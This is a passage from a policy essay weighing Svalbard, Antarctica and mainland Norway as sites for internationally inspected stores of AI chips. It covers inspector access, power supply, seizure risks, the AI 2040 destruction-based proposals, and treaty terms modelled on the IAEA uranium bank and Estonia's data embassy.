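Inspectors could reach Longyearbyen quickly enough in normal weather. Airlines fly there from the mainland throughout the year, and a team that had just missed a flight could charter a plane. Chinese or American inspectors would need permission to pass through mainland Norway, which the parties to the agreement should arrange in advance. A site elsewhere on Svalbard might take too long to reach, because no roads connect the settlements. Inspectors would have to continue by helicopter, small plane, boat or snowmobile, and winter storms can stop all four.

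In principle, inspectors can reach the Antarctic sites easily enough in summer, but no airline sells tickets to McMurdo. They would need seats on an American or New Zealand government aircraft, or their own plane and someone willing to refuel it. Pilots sometimes turn back to Christchurch after hours in the air because the weather at McMurdo has changed. Weather can delay inspectors even in midsummer, as it delayed the Australian team at Molodezhnaya.

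Antarctica is very hard for inspectors to reach in winter. McMurdo receives only a few flights, and the South Pole normally receives none for more than eight months. A government that wanted to misuse a working site could wait until the last plane had left. The only real solution would be for inspectors from rival countries to spend the winter there, although an inspector who fell ill might have no replacement until spring.

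Twelve hours would be short enough for a small site but not for a large one. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors who left as soon as an alarm sounded could arrive before the run finished. With 100,000 H100s, the run would take less than three hours, about as long as the flight from Oslo to Longyearbyen.

### Supplying a cold store

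Keeping the chips switched off would remove most of the power problem. Lights, cameras, alarms, dehumidifiers and some heating might need 50 kilowatts, as much as 36 working H100s use. Generating this power for a year would take about 110,000 litres of diesel, around one per cent of what Longyearbyen or McMurdo uses. Testing a sample of the chips one server at a time would add about 10 kilowatts during inspections. The wind, solar and battery system that Babinec and colleagues modelled could supply more than twice the total.

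Moving the chips would be manageable. A hundred thousand H100s in eight-chip servers would weigh about 1,600 tonnes. One cargo ship could carry them all, while a large military transport plane would need about thirty flights. The servers would need careful packing against shocks, salt air and condensation. The draft agreement would let inspectors watch every transfer, and could require a record of who had the chips at each stage. On the way to McMurdo, the cargo might pass through a home port, a transfer port and a pier in the ice, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody swapped the chips at any of them.

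Antarctica's shipping season would not fit the draft's schedule. If the agreement took effect on 1 March, its 120-day deadline for consolidating the chips would expire at the end of June, during the polar night, and the next cargo ship would not reach McMurdo until the following January or February. The parties would have to keep the chips sealed at home for most of a year, and if they could trust that arrangement for so long, they might not need Antarctica. A ship could reach Longyearbyen well before the deadline.

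Fast access would matter less at a cold store, because a thief could not use the chips there. A tamper seal or motion sensor could raise the alarm over a satellite phone, and inspectors might have days to respond. In an Antarctic winter, inspectors might be unable to reach the site for months, though the thief would also have trouble leaving.

### Mainland Norway

Norway could offer a mainland site with a far better electricity supply. The data centre at Tydal will have 133 megawatts, all from hydropower, which is almost as much as 100,000 H100s would need. The site was used to mine bitcoin, and its owner, the Singapore-registered company Bitdeer, is converting it in two stages, due at the end of 2026 and in the first quarter of 2027. An American AI laboratory that neither side has named will use the computing. The contract is worth 55 billion kroner over 16 years, according to Digi.no, so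 companies trust Norway to host expensive chips. Trondheim's airport, which has international flights, is less than two hours away by road.

Narvik, in northern Norway, has also attracted large investments. Epoch AI tracks a Microsoft site there, and Aker, Nscale and OpenAI have announced Stargate Norway, also in Narvik, as OpenAI's first data centre in Europe. Narvik has cold Arctic air, but it also has roads, a railway, an ice-free port and a connection to the national grid.

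The diesel for each kilowatt-hour on Svalbard would cost nearly two kroner, excluding the cost of the engines. On the mainland, since December 2021, the government has subsidised households whenever the price of electricity rises above about three-quarters of a krone per kilowatt-hour. In theory Norway could lay a power cable to Longyearbyen, but it would have to be perhaps 1,000 kilometres long, compared with 720 for the cable between Norway and Britain. Carrying data over long distances is much cheaper than carrying electricity, so it would make more sense to put the chips beside the mainland's hydropower and let their users connect from anywhere.

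Mainland power is no longer plentiful. On 3 December 2026 a majority in the Norwegian parliament agreed on a compromise to regulate data centres and end cryptocurrency mining. Holm (2026), in *Now the Norwegian Parliament Wants to Regulate Data Centres*, complains that national and local politicians already had the legal tools to do this but let investors build freely, and blames that inaction for record prices and a looming shortage. The commentary is openly partisan about the politicians' motives, but it shows how contentious the subject has become. An international chip site would compete for power with Norwegian homes and factories, and the government would have to justify connecting it to the grid.

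On the Norwegian mainland, inspectors would depend on the same government as on Svalbard. Foreign users would lose the 1920 treaty's guarantee of equal treatment and its ban on warlike use, so the AI agreement would have to replace both. In return, they would get a site that could run 100,000 H100s without fuel delivered by tanker.

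## Who could seize or destroy the chips

A site on Svalbard or beside Norwegian hydropower would be on land that Norway polices, and Norway might one day decide to keep the chips. In Antarctica, a claimant state or the country running the station might try to take them. A great power could send ships and aircraft to Svalbard or Antarctica. The harm from a seizure would depend on what the seizer could do with the chips before anyone intervened.

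### From taking the building to using the chips

Whoever captured a working site would have power, cooling and a network. Passwords might lock them out of the installed software, but their engineers could wipe the servers and load new software, probably within days. They could copy a trained model even faster if they could access it. A one-terabyte model would fit on a portable drive and take about half an hour to copy at 500 megabytes a second. Whoever retook the site could not be sure of finding every copy, even if they recovered all the chips.

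Training a new model would take longer. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations is less than three hours' work for 100,000 H100s, but Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. At the draft's rate, a run of that size would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or 59 days

The tanks planned for Longyearbyen's new power station would hold enough diesel to run such a site for about 20 days. Hijackers who wanted to train a model on that scale would have to refill the tanks twice, and other governments could stop them by keeping tankers away.

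Anyone who seized a cold store would have the processors but almost none of the equipment needed to run them, so they would have to move the chips to a data centre. When xAI, the company behind Grok, built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia. That is a good benchmark for a very fast installation in a building that is ready. The estimates below are for 100,000 H100s, carried by a cargo ship at 14 knots to a port near an empty data centre that is ready for them.

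| Step | From Longyearbyen | From McMurdo |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a ship | days | days in late summer, otherwise up to 11 months |
| Loading 12,500 servers | several days | several days |
| Voyage | about 2 days to Murmansk | about 6 days to New Zealand |
| Installation | about 3 weeks | about 3 weeks |
| Reaching 10²⁴ operations | under 3 hours | under 3 hours |

A well-prepared thief could therefore be using chips from a Svalbard cold store about a month after the break-in, and chips from an Antarctic one between five weeks and a year after. A thief without an empty 140-megawatt data centre would have to build one or displace other computing.

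Remoteness would slow a rescue as well as an attack. Norwegian troops could fly from the mainland to Longyearbyen in about two hours, but captors could block the runway with a few lorries, and a ship from Tromsø would take a day and a half. If captors took an Antarctic site in winter, rescuers might not reach it before spring. The delay would hurt the rescuers at a working site, because the chips would keep running, but it would mostly hurt the thieves at a cold store, where the chips are switched off.

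### Norway

Norway could seize a Svalbard site within hours, since the Governor's police are already in Longyearbyen and the state owns the power company. Norway could also start using the chips sooner than anyone else, because the north of the country has ports, hydropower and data centres.

Norway would be unlikely to seize the chips for money, since a hundred thousand H100s cost about $3.1 billion in mid-2025 and its sovereign wealth fund holds around $2 trillion. It would be more likely to keep them for political reasons. If China attacked Taiwan, for example, Washington would probably ask Norway not to return China's chips, and Norway could freeze them under sanctions law without ever switching them on.

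The Netherlands, another NATO member, took similar action in September 2025, when it used an emergency law from 1952 to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip manufacturer in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of parts, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. China has also put pressure on Norway, freezing political relations for six years after the Nobel committee in Oslo awarded the 2010 Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo.

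China would probably go no further than this kind of economic retaliation against Norway. The United States could threaten to withdraw military support if Norway kept American chips. Neither country could easily use force, because an attack on Longyearbyen would endanger its residents and be an attack on a NATO member.

### A claimant state or the country running the station

An Antarctic claimant would gain little by seizing a chip site. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, the seizure could not strengthen its claim, and sending soldiers to seize the site would breach Article I. Some claimants would also struggle to get there. Australia has one icebreaker, and its Casey station is about 3,400 kilometres from Hobart. Argentina and Chile are better placed because both have navies, as well as permanent bases on or near the Antarctic Peninsula.

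Claimants have more power over a captor's journey home. Most traffic to the continent passes through ports and airports in New Zealand, Australia, Chile, Argentina and South Africa, all of which except South Africa are claimants. New Zealand could hold a shipment of stolen chips that landed at Christchurch. A captor who expected this would sail straight home instead, a trip of about three weeks from McMurdo to California.

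The country running the station would not need an expedition, because its own staff would already be inside. It would do best at a working site, starting just after the last ship or plane of the summer had left. Suppose it had 10,000 H100s and used them without interruption for 240 days, roughly the period when the South Pole normally receives no flights:

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 20.7 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations

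That is 200 times the level the MIRI draft prohibits. The station would need about 20 million litres of diesel for it, all delivered before winter, so an unusually large fuel delivery would be a warning. Once winter had started, other governments could impose sanctions but would struggle to reach the building. Remote locks on the chips would be very useful in that situation, once robust ones exist.

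At a cold store, the same operator would spend the winter guarding boxed chips it couldn't use. Its opponents would have months to organise a response before a ship could collect the chips. They could hardly stop the ship, because a government vessel on non-commercial service is immune from other states' jurisdiction on the high seas, and boarding one that belonged to a great power would risk war.

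### A great power with ships and aircraft

The United States and China would gain little computing power from a raid. The American data centre Colossus 2 alone has eleven times the computing power of a store of 100,000 H100s. Either country might still want to deny the chips to a rival, but it would only need to destroy them to do so. Russia would gain the most from stealing the store's chips, because it has far fewer advanced chips and Western export controls prevent it from legally buying more.

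Russia is also well placed to reach Svalbard. Its air base at Nagurskoye, on Franz Josef Land, is about 700 kilometres from Longyearbyen, closer than Tromsø on the Norwegian mainland, which is about 950 kilometres away. Longyearbyen has an airport and a small police force but no garrison, so a few hundred soldiers could probably take a chip store in a morning. To remove the chips, they would have to hold the harbour for several days while they loaded the servers, then sail a slow cargo ship home past Norwegian and allied aircraft. If the chips were already running, the soldiers could use them on site at once, but they would have to protect a power station and its fuel for as long as they stayed.

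Antarctica has no garrison or police force to stop a great power from seizing or destroying the chips. The United States could get there most easily, because it already flies large transport aircraft to McMurdo and operates ski-equipped ones for landing on snow. China or Russia would depend mainly on ships and could act only in summer. A raid by any of them would break Article I of the Antarctic Treaty, but the treaty parties have no joint force to send in response.

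### Svalbard in the Second World War

The Svalbard Treaty did not keep the islands out of the Second World War, although Germany had joined the treaty in 1925. When German forces occupied mainland Norway in 1940, they left the islands alone, and the miners kept working for more than a year.

In August 1941 a mostly Canadian Allied force landed on Svalbard, evacuated the Norwegian and Soviet inhabitants, and burned the coal stocks so that Germany could not use them. Within weeks, Germany set up weather stations there. Weather over Svalbard helps forecasters predict conditions further south, and both sides needed those forecasts for the Arctic convoys. In May 1942 Norway's government in exile sent about 80 men in two small ships to reoccupy the islands. German aircraft caught the ships in the ice near Barentsburg, sank one and set fire to the other.

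The largest attack came on 8 September 1943, when the battleships *Tirpitz* and *Scharnhorst* arrived with nine destroyers. German troops landed, burned much of Longyearbyen and Barentsburg, and left the same day. An American cruiser brought relief to the Norwegian garrison about six weeks later. Eleven Germans at a weather station on the island of Nordaustlandet surrendered in September 1945, four months after the rest of the German forces, because nobody had come to collect them.

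Svalbard was undefended in 1940, but this did the islanders no harm while neither side in the Second World War had much use for the place. The two sides later fought over it, first for coal and then for weather data. A chip store would give a country at war a new reason to go there. The Svalbard Treaty's ban on using the islands for "warlike purposes" did not restrain Germany and probably would not restrain that country either.

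An ally has also threatened Norway's control of Svalbard. In November 1944 the Soviet Union demanded joint rule over the islands, while its troops occupied the north-eastern corner of Norway, from which they had just driven the Germans. It did not land on Svalbard, however, and its troops left northern Norway in September 1945. Norway eventually refused the demand, and Soviet miners returned to Barentsburg under the old treaty.

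This episode suggests that Moscow may press for a change in Svalbard's status without using force. Norway's wartime offer of joint defence also shows chip depositors that a host can be pressed to change the terms when it is weakest.

### Hope Bay and Southern Thule

In 1952, before the Antarctic Treaty existed, Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula. The party had landed from the ship *John Biscoe* to rebuild a base that had burned down, and the sailors forced them back to the ship. The governor of the Falkland Islands sailed south with marines aboard the frigate *Burghead Bay* and arrived within days. The Argentines withdrew, the British rebuilt their base, and Argentina told London that its local commander had exceeded his orders.

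Britain could respond quickly because it was summer and a British warship was at Stanley, about 1,300 kilometres away. Responding at the South Pole, or in July, would have been far harder. The incident also shows how a junior officer might start a crisis at an isolated site without any decision from the capital.

An occupation can last for years. In November 1976 Argentina secretly set up a station on Southern Thule, an uninhabited island that Britain claimed. The British discovered it within weeks and protested, but they did not remove it until June 1982, after the Falklands War. The island lies about 60 kilometres north of 60° south, where the Antarctic Treaty area begins, so the treaty did not apply. Britain tolerated the station for nearly six years partly because it did little harm, and could hardly have waited that long if an opponent had been running a captured data centre.

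### Decades of peace

Both treaties have a much better record since those episodes. Nobody has fought on Svalbard since 1945, even though Norwegian and Soviet mining towns stood a few dozen kilometres apart throughout the Cold War and the Soviet population was usually larger. The Antarctic Treaty parties have never fought one another south of 60°S. When two of them, Britain and Argentina, fought the Falklands War in 1982, the fighting stayed north of that line, and delegates from both countries attended a treaty meeting on minerals in Wellington in June, the month the war ended.

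The treaties helped keep the peace in both places. They gave rivals a lawful way to be present, so no government had to fight for access, and inspections in Antarctica made it harder to hide a base. But this history is weak evidence of how states would behave around AI chips, because neither place has held anything that could quickly change the balance of power. A research station is worth little to a great power, while a state that captured a working chip site could use it to produce something valuable in a few weeks.

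### Russian intentions and NATO's guarantee

Bouffard, the Alaskan specialist who proposed a registry of infrastructure on Svalbard, thinks that Russia has plans to take the islands and would carry them out as fast as possible if it saw both the need and the opportunity. In Bouffard's account, Svalbard would give Russia a forward position for sensors and forces that would help protect the Kola Peninsula, where its Northern Fleet is based, and the fleet's route to the North Atlantic. Russia fears that Norway and its allies will turn the islands into a stronghold and obstruct the fleet. Bouffard believes that Russia has been preparing for years to take Svalbard, through activities short of war.

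This judgement about military planning rests on an opinion article, which is weak evidence for plans that would be secret. Andreas Østhagen of Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute has generally argued that a war that began elsewhere is more likely to spread to Svalbard than Russia is to start one over the islands. Russia's recent behaviour fits that view. When Norway arrested the *Professor Molchanov* in 2026, Russia summoned an ambassador and its state coal company went to court.

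The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because Bouffard's scenario also depends on a military need. A chip store could affect both assessments, because it would make the islands more valuable in a crisis, and Russia might see foreign specialists and security equipment there as the stronghold it fears.

NATO's guarantee covers Svalbard. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Article 6 includes islands under a member's jurisdiction in the North Atlantic area north of the Tropic of Cancer. The Svalbard Treaty does not exempt the islands from this guarantee, though it bars Norway from fortifying them in advance of an attack. The Soviet Union protested in 1951 when NATO included the islands in the area of its Atlantic command, and Norway replied that it would not allow bases there.

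NATO's guarantee leaves each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include armed force. It strongly deters a Russian landing. It would be less useful against a theft that no one could firmly attribute, or against Russian police who arrived in Barentsburg claiming to protect Russian citizens, because the allies would first have to agree that an armed attack had taken place.

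NATO's guarantee also has a political drawback for a chip store shared with China, because it protects Norway's territory and not the depositors' property. If Norway withheld Chinese processors, NATO would not help China. If China sent a ship to take them back by force, the alliance could treat that as an attack on Norway. NATO's founders also did not design the guarantee for disputes between members. In January 2025 Donald Trump, shortly before returning to the presidency, refused to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. No comparable guarantee covers Antarctica, and NATO's applies only north of the Tropic of Cancer.

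### Sites chosen so that rivals can destroy them

Some recent proposals would put the chips where rivals could destroy them, instead of protecting them from rivals. The best-known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released on 9 July (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It is intended as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and let each other inspect their data centres.

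The plan limits how fast AI research may move but lets companies go on building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out what would happen if the deal then broke down. The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster in 2033, and about 600 times faster by 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040.

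The plan would ensure that new data centres do not survive a breakdown, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, explains two methods in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July. Under the first, American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. Kokotajlo recognises that governments might distrust this mechanism, so the second method relies on geography. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada.

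If the deal collapsed, China and the United States could each send troops into the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff at each site to destroy their own chips before the troops arrive. Both countries would lose expensive hardware, but neither would have to fire missiles at the other's home territory, as China might have to if the chips were in data centres in Northern Virginia.

Another design from 2026 would share the power to destroy the chips among many more states. An international organisation would gather most advanced computing in one or a few monitored facilities. About 30 per cent of the members could together switch the chips off remotely. In extreme cases, a single state with the means could attack a facility. The sites would be far from cities so that such an attack would kill few people. But the organisation would start with existing large training centres, some of which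 are close to cities, so this safeguard would not fully apply in the early years.

### Whether exposed sites would invite an attack

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerable data centres may make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence depends largely on weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, so a government that receives a warning can wait to find out whether it is real. A data centre within a rival's reach cannot survive such a strike. If Washington suspected that China was about to take its Mongolian sites, it would have a reason to use the chips at once or to move against the Canadian sites first. Beijing could reason the same way, and a false alarm might be enough to make either government act. Friedman also expects attempts to seize or sabotage the sites.

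Data centres on foreign soil have already been targeted in an ordinary war. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The damage caused outages across the region. The host countries bore the attack, although an American company owned the buildings.

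Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography rather than as sovereign countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo did not answer Friedman directly, but the interview covers the same issue. If Canada refused, the parties could choose another country. Kokotajlo thinks several would volunteer, because hosting would bring them money, perhaps a share in the data centres, and "some amount of hard power over the GPUs". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, similarly says that other countries would be offered benefits for following the rules, including data centres on their territory.

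Giving hosts the power to destroy the data centres resolves the question of whether they would agree, but it makes the seizure problem harder. A host could also threaten to destroy them for its own reasons. Kokotajlo accepts that the talks about who could destroy what would be complicated and might fail. Norway would be in a similar position on Svalbard, except that it already belongs to one side's alliance.

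Kokotajlo's main response to the risk of pre-emption is that a government that destroyed the other side's chips would lose its own and severely damage its economy, so it would do this only to stop something worse. This is a reasonable argument that governments would not attack over tariffs. It is weaker in Friedman's case, where a government already expects to lose its data centres and is deciding whether to strike first.

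The online essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the warning would be much less clear than in a nuclear crisis. Radar can detect missiles, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that a training run had become dangerous. The essay also describes a scenario in which China triggers the destruction deliberately if its economy depends less on AI than America's does. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the current lack of any agreement.

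### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Forethought's main worry is that a government would hesitate to destroy anything, the reverse of Friedman's. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return, whereas both sides would keep theirs if China joined the race instead. The American developers might also have copied their models elsewhere before the strike, in which case China would have wrecked its own economy and still be behind. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the 2030s could make up most of the physical economy.

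A government might do nothing during a slow dispute over a risky experiment, when it would have time to weigh the consequences, but act too soon in a sudden military crisis, when it might fear losing its chips within hours. Kokotajlo accepts that the threat might fail in a slow dispute, but argues that a danger too small to provoke a strike would also be less serious than the risks the world faces now.

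Forethought also describes how a country could cheat by secretly disabling its data centre's shutdown mechanism and flying in troops to hold the site for a few days while the computing finished. It suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres and the surrounding area. Antarctica and Svalbard partly meet that condition, because the Antarctic Treaty prohibits military bases and Norway would not accept foreign troops on Svalbard. But the American armed forces supply McMurdo, so keeping them away from an American site there would be difficult.

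Neither place would suit a design that relies on destroying the chips very well. A strike on Longyearbyen would endanger a civilian town and attack NATO territory, which is the kind of escalation Kokotajlo wants to avoid. An Antarctic site could be far from any town, but McMurdo is some 13,500 kilometres from Beijing, and a missile with that range would look like a nuclear one on radar. Cutting off the diesel supply would be safer, but operators with full tanks could finish a prohibited run long before the fuel ran out.

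According to Forethought, *AI 2040* lets countries keep chips in cold storage at about their pre-deal levels, and the mutual threat of destruction would not cover these chips. In 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China 20 per cent, but they would hold 80 and 8 per cent of the reserve. If both sides carried out the threat, China would fall from about half of the American level to a tenth of it. China would therefore have less reason than the United States to start the destruction, and a strong interest in what happened to the American reserve.

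Putting that reserve on neutral ground might reassure China, but a building that protected the chips from thieves could also stop a rival from destroying them in time to prevent a breakout. A vault deep inside a mountain, like the seed vault, would be fairly safe from both theft and attack. A shed above ground would be easier to destroy from the air, but also much easier to rob.

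## What an agreement would have to add

The Svalbard Treaty of 1920 and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contain no rules for storing equipment that is worth billions of dollars and that a thief could use within weeks. An agreement to keep AI chips in either place would have to settle who owns them, who may enter the building, who must consent before chips leave, what happens when a party withdraws, and who pays. Governments have negotiated similar terms for a uranium store in Kazakhstan and for some Estonian government servers in Luxembourg.

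### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA keeps a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for reactor fuel, in eastern Kazakhstan. A country whose normal supply fails can ask for some, so it has less reason to build an enrichment plant that could also make material for weapons. The Arms Control Association (2015) traces the bank to September 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the IAEA raised another $100 million. The bank opened thirteen years later.

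The IAEA bought and owns the uranium, while the warehouse belongs to its operator, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. Kazakh law applies inside the store by default under the host agreement, the IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement du Kazakhstan* (2017). But Kazakhstan may not search, confiscate or expropriate the IAEA's property, whether through its police, its courts or a new law.

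Entry normally requires the consent of the IAEA's Director General. The exceptions are safety inspections by Kazakh regulators, the operator's contracted work, and emergencies. The operator must record these entries and report them to the IAEA. The agency's staff may enter at any time and fit locks and seals, though Kazakhstan may escort them. The full text in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) also lets the agency install equipment to guard against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, while Kazakhstan provides the police.

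Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA needed other countries' permission to move the uranium. It signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, according to its announcement, and made another with China. According to FAOLEX's abstract, the *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation and the IAEA* names the state nuclear corporation Rosatom as the responsible body and commits Russia to ensuring safe transit. The first shipment took more than four weeks to travel by lorry to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan, according to *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational* (2019) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The second and last shipment, of uranium that Russia had enriched, came from a Kazakh company in December 2019 (the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank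 in Kazakhstan* (2019)).

Nobody has tested the process for releasing the uranium. By August 2024 no country had asked for any, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The Director General decides whether a request meets criteria set by the IAEA's board, but has never had to make a disputed decision. It is also unclear whether Russia or China would let a shipment through to a country they were in a dispute with. Kazakhstan has had little reason to keep the uranium, because it would need much more enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon, whereas AI chips can be used without further processing.

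Iran's uranium may become a harder test. In June 2026 RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian for the uranium under a deal between Tehran and Washington. Iran would be a reluctant depositor, as many chip owners would be, and its rivals would care a great deal whether the material stayed in the store.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

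Estonia keeps servers in Luxembourg with the data its government would need if it lost its main servers at home. It asked for a separate treaty to cover them instead of relying on the Vienna Convention, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies. Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test in court whether the convention covered servers.

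The resulting *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), published by Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés, protects the data centre's premises, equipment and data. Luxembourg's officials, including its police and judges, may not enter without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. The people who work there get no immunity. The agreement gives Estonia less than Siim Sikkut, then its chief information officer, described when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the data centre is not legally an embassy, and Luxembourg's law still applies where international and EU law leave gaps.

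| Term | Uranium bank | Data embassy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by the host without consent | Safety inspections, the operator's work, emergencies | Emergencies only |
| Immunity for visiting staff | From arrest, and from prosecution for official acts | None |
| Rent | One euro a year | A lease at an agreed cost |
| Disputes | Three arbitrators | Three arbitrators |
| Duration | Ten-year terms, renewed unless one side gives a year's notice | Until either side gives 24 months' notice |
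| After it ends | The uranium leaves; the IAEA pays unless Kazakhstan broke the agreement | Luxembourg may hand the servers only to Estonia's representative |

The first term of the uranium agreement ends in January 2027. It will renew automatically unless either side gave notice by January 2026.

A chip store could borrow the handover clause in the Estonian agreement for cases where two governments claim the same deposit. Under that clause, if Luxembourg cannot tell who represents Estonia, perhaps because another country has occupied it, Luxembourg must protect the servers as it would its own archives until a legal representative appears.

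The rest of the model is a poor fit for a working site. Estonia wanted to keep everyone else out, but the parties to an AI agreement would want inspectors from rival countries inside. Under the Estonian terms alone, a government could run a large data centre abroad that neither the host country nor its rivals could check.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia has proposed offering similar protection on a much larger scale. In April 2025 its communications regulator began consulting on a Global AI Hub Law. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three kinds of hub, and data embassies that would operate under a foreign country's laws. The guest country would be the only operator of a "private hub", according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025).

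The draft does not appear to have become law. Tayara's newspaper column, *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model*, described it as moving towards enactment, but a guide by the law firm CMS, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, says it has not been enacted.

Analysts told Computer Weekly that the proposed embassy status might help Saudi Arabia obtain chips that American export controls kept out. Nvidia then announced a sale of 18,000 advanced chips to a Saudi state fund before the law existed, just as the United States was loosening those controls. American policy evidently mattered more to the sale than Saudi legal protection did. Such a law would also protect depositors less than a treaty would, because the host country could repeal it on its own.

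### Title and immunity

An international agency could hardly afford to buy the chips the way the IAEA bought the uranium for its fuel bank. At mid-2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. The EEAS puts the cost of setting up the uranium bank and running it for 20 years at $150 million, about a twentieth of that. Owners would therefore have to keep title to the chips while the agency took possession of them.

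The Kazakh agreement defines the IAEA's property to include assets that the agency only holds or administers for its official functions. A chip agreement with the same definition would protect a company's processors in the store from creditors such as Naftogaz, which had a Russian ship arrested on Svalbard in 2026.

Creditors would reasonably object if owners could use a chip store to avoid ordinary debts. In 2023 CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100 chips and other assets. The agreement could let a lender take ownership of stored chips after a default but not remove them. The new owner would have to follow the same release rules as the old one.

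Immunity from the host would not protect chips from their owner's government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* notes that the United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. It also estimates that American companies operate 48 per cent of data centre projects outside the United States, measured by investment. Each depositor's government would therefore have to promise not to order its companies to remove chips or copy models from the site.

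### Resident inspectors

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first. A permanent team would need visas, housing and protection from arrest. Under Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA, the agency's staff get free visas, which allow repeated entry if the agency asks. Kazakhstan also may not make them leave because of their official work, a rule aimed at preventing expulsions like North Korea's.

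Immunity can protect a corrupt inspector. The IAEA's Director General must waive an inspector's immunity when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. A chip agreement would need a similar rule for an inspector who stole an AI model, and someone outside the inspector's own government would have to make the decision. In Antarctica, the agreement would also have to deal with Article VIII of the Antarctic Treaty, under which only their own country's courts can try designated observers.

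### Joint consent for withdrawal

Rivals are unlikely to let one official decide when chips may leave, as the uranium bank does. They might each hold a key instead. Suppose there are *n* keyholders and *k* of them must agree to a release. Then:

keyholders needed for a wrongful release = *k*

keyholders needed to block a release = *n* − *k* + 1

The number of keyholders needed to release the chips and the number needed to block a release always add up to one more than the total. For a given number of keyholders, any rule that makes a wrongful release harder therefore also makes deadlock easier. If the United States, China and Norway held the keys and all three had to agree, any one of them could block the chips' release indefinitely. If two were enough, Norway and the United States, which are NATO allies, could release American chips over China's objection. With five keyholders and a threshold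 of four, no single government could block a release, but any two could.

The United States and China would probably both insist on a veto over large releases. The parties could set a lower threshold for routine matters, such as sending broken chips for destruction. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, already uses shared keys. At least three of seven trusted volunteers must take part before its staff can use the master key that secures the system.

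Each government could put its own padlock on the door of a cold store, but a thief could cut through all of them, so they would mainly show that someone had broken in. Until robust cryptographic locks inside the chips exist, the rule on consent would depend on guards and on the host's cooperation.

### Leaving and paying

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice. A chip agreement would need a longer notice period and a rule for what happens to the chips a departing country has stored. If the store returned them when the notice expired, the country could plan its breakout around that date.

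One solution would be to release every country's chips at the same pace once any country withdraws. Suppose the United States had deposited 80,000 chips and China 20,000. If China gave notice, the store could return a tenth of each deposit every month, so the ratio of released chips would stay at four to one. Neither country would get its chips back first, but either could end the arrangement by leaving. The alternative is to keep the departing country's chips and compensate it. That would be safer for the countries that stayed, but governments would be much less willing to deposit chips. Between the United States and China, equal release seems easier to negotiate.

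The host might also leave the agreement. Kazakhstan must pay to move the uranium abroad if its own serious breach ends the agreement. A chip agreement should include a similar term and name a second site in advance, especially for Antarctica, where the next cargo ship might be almost a year away.

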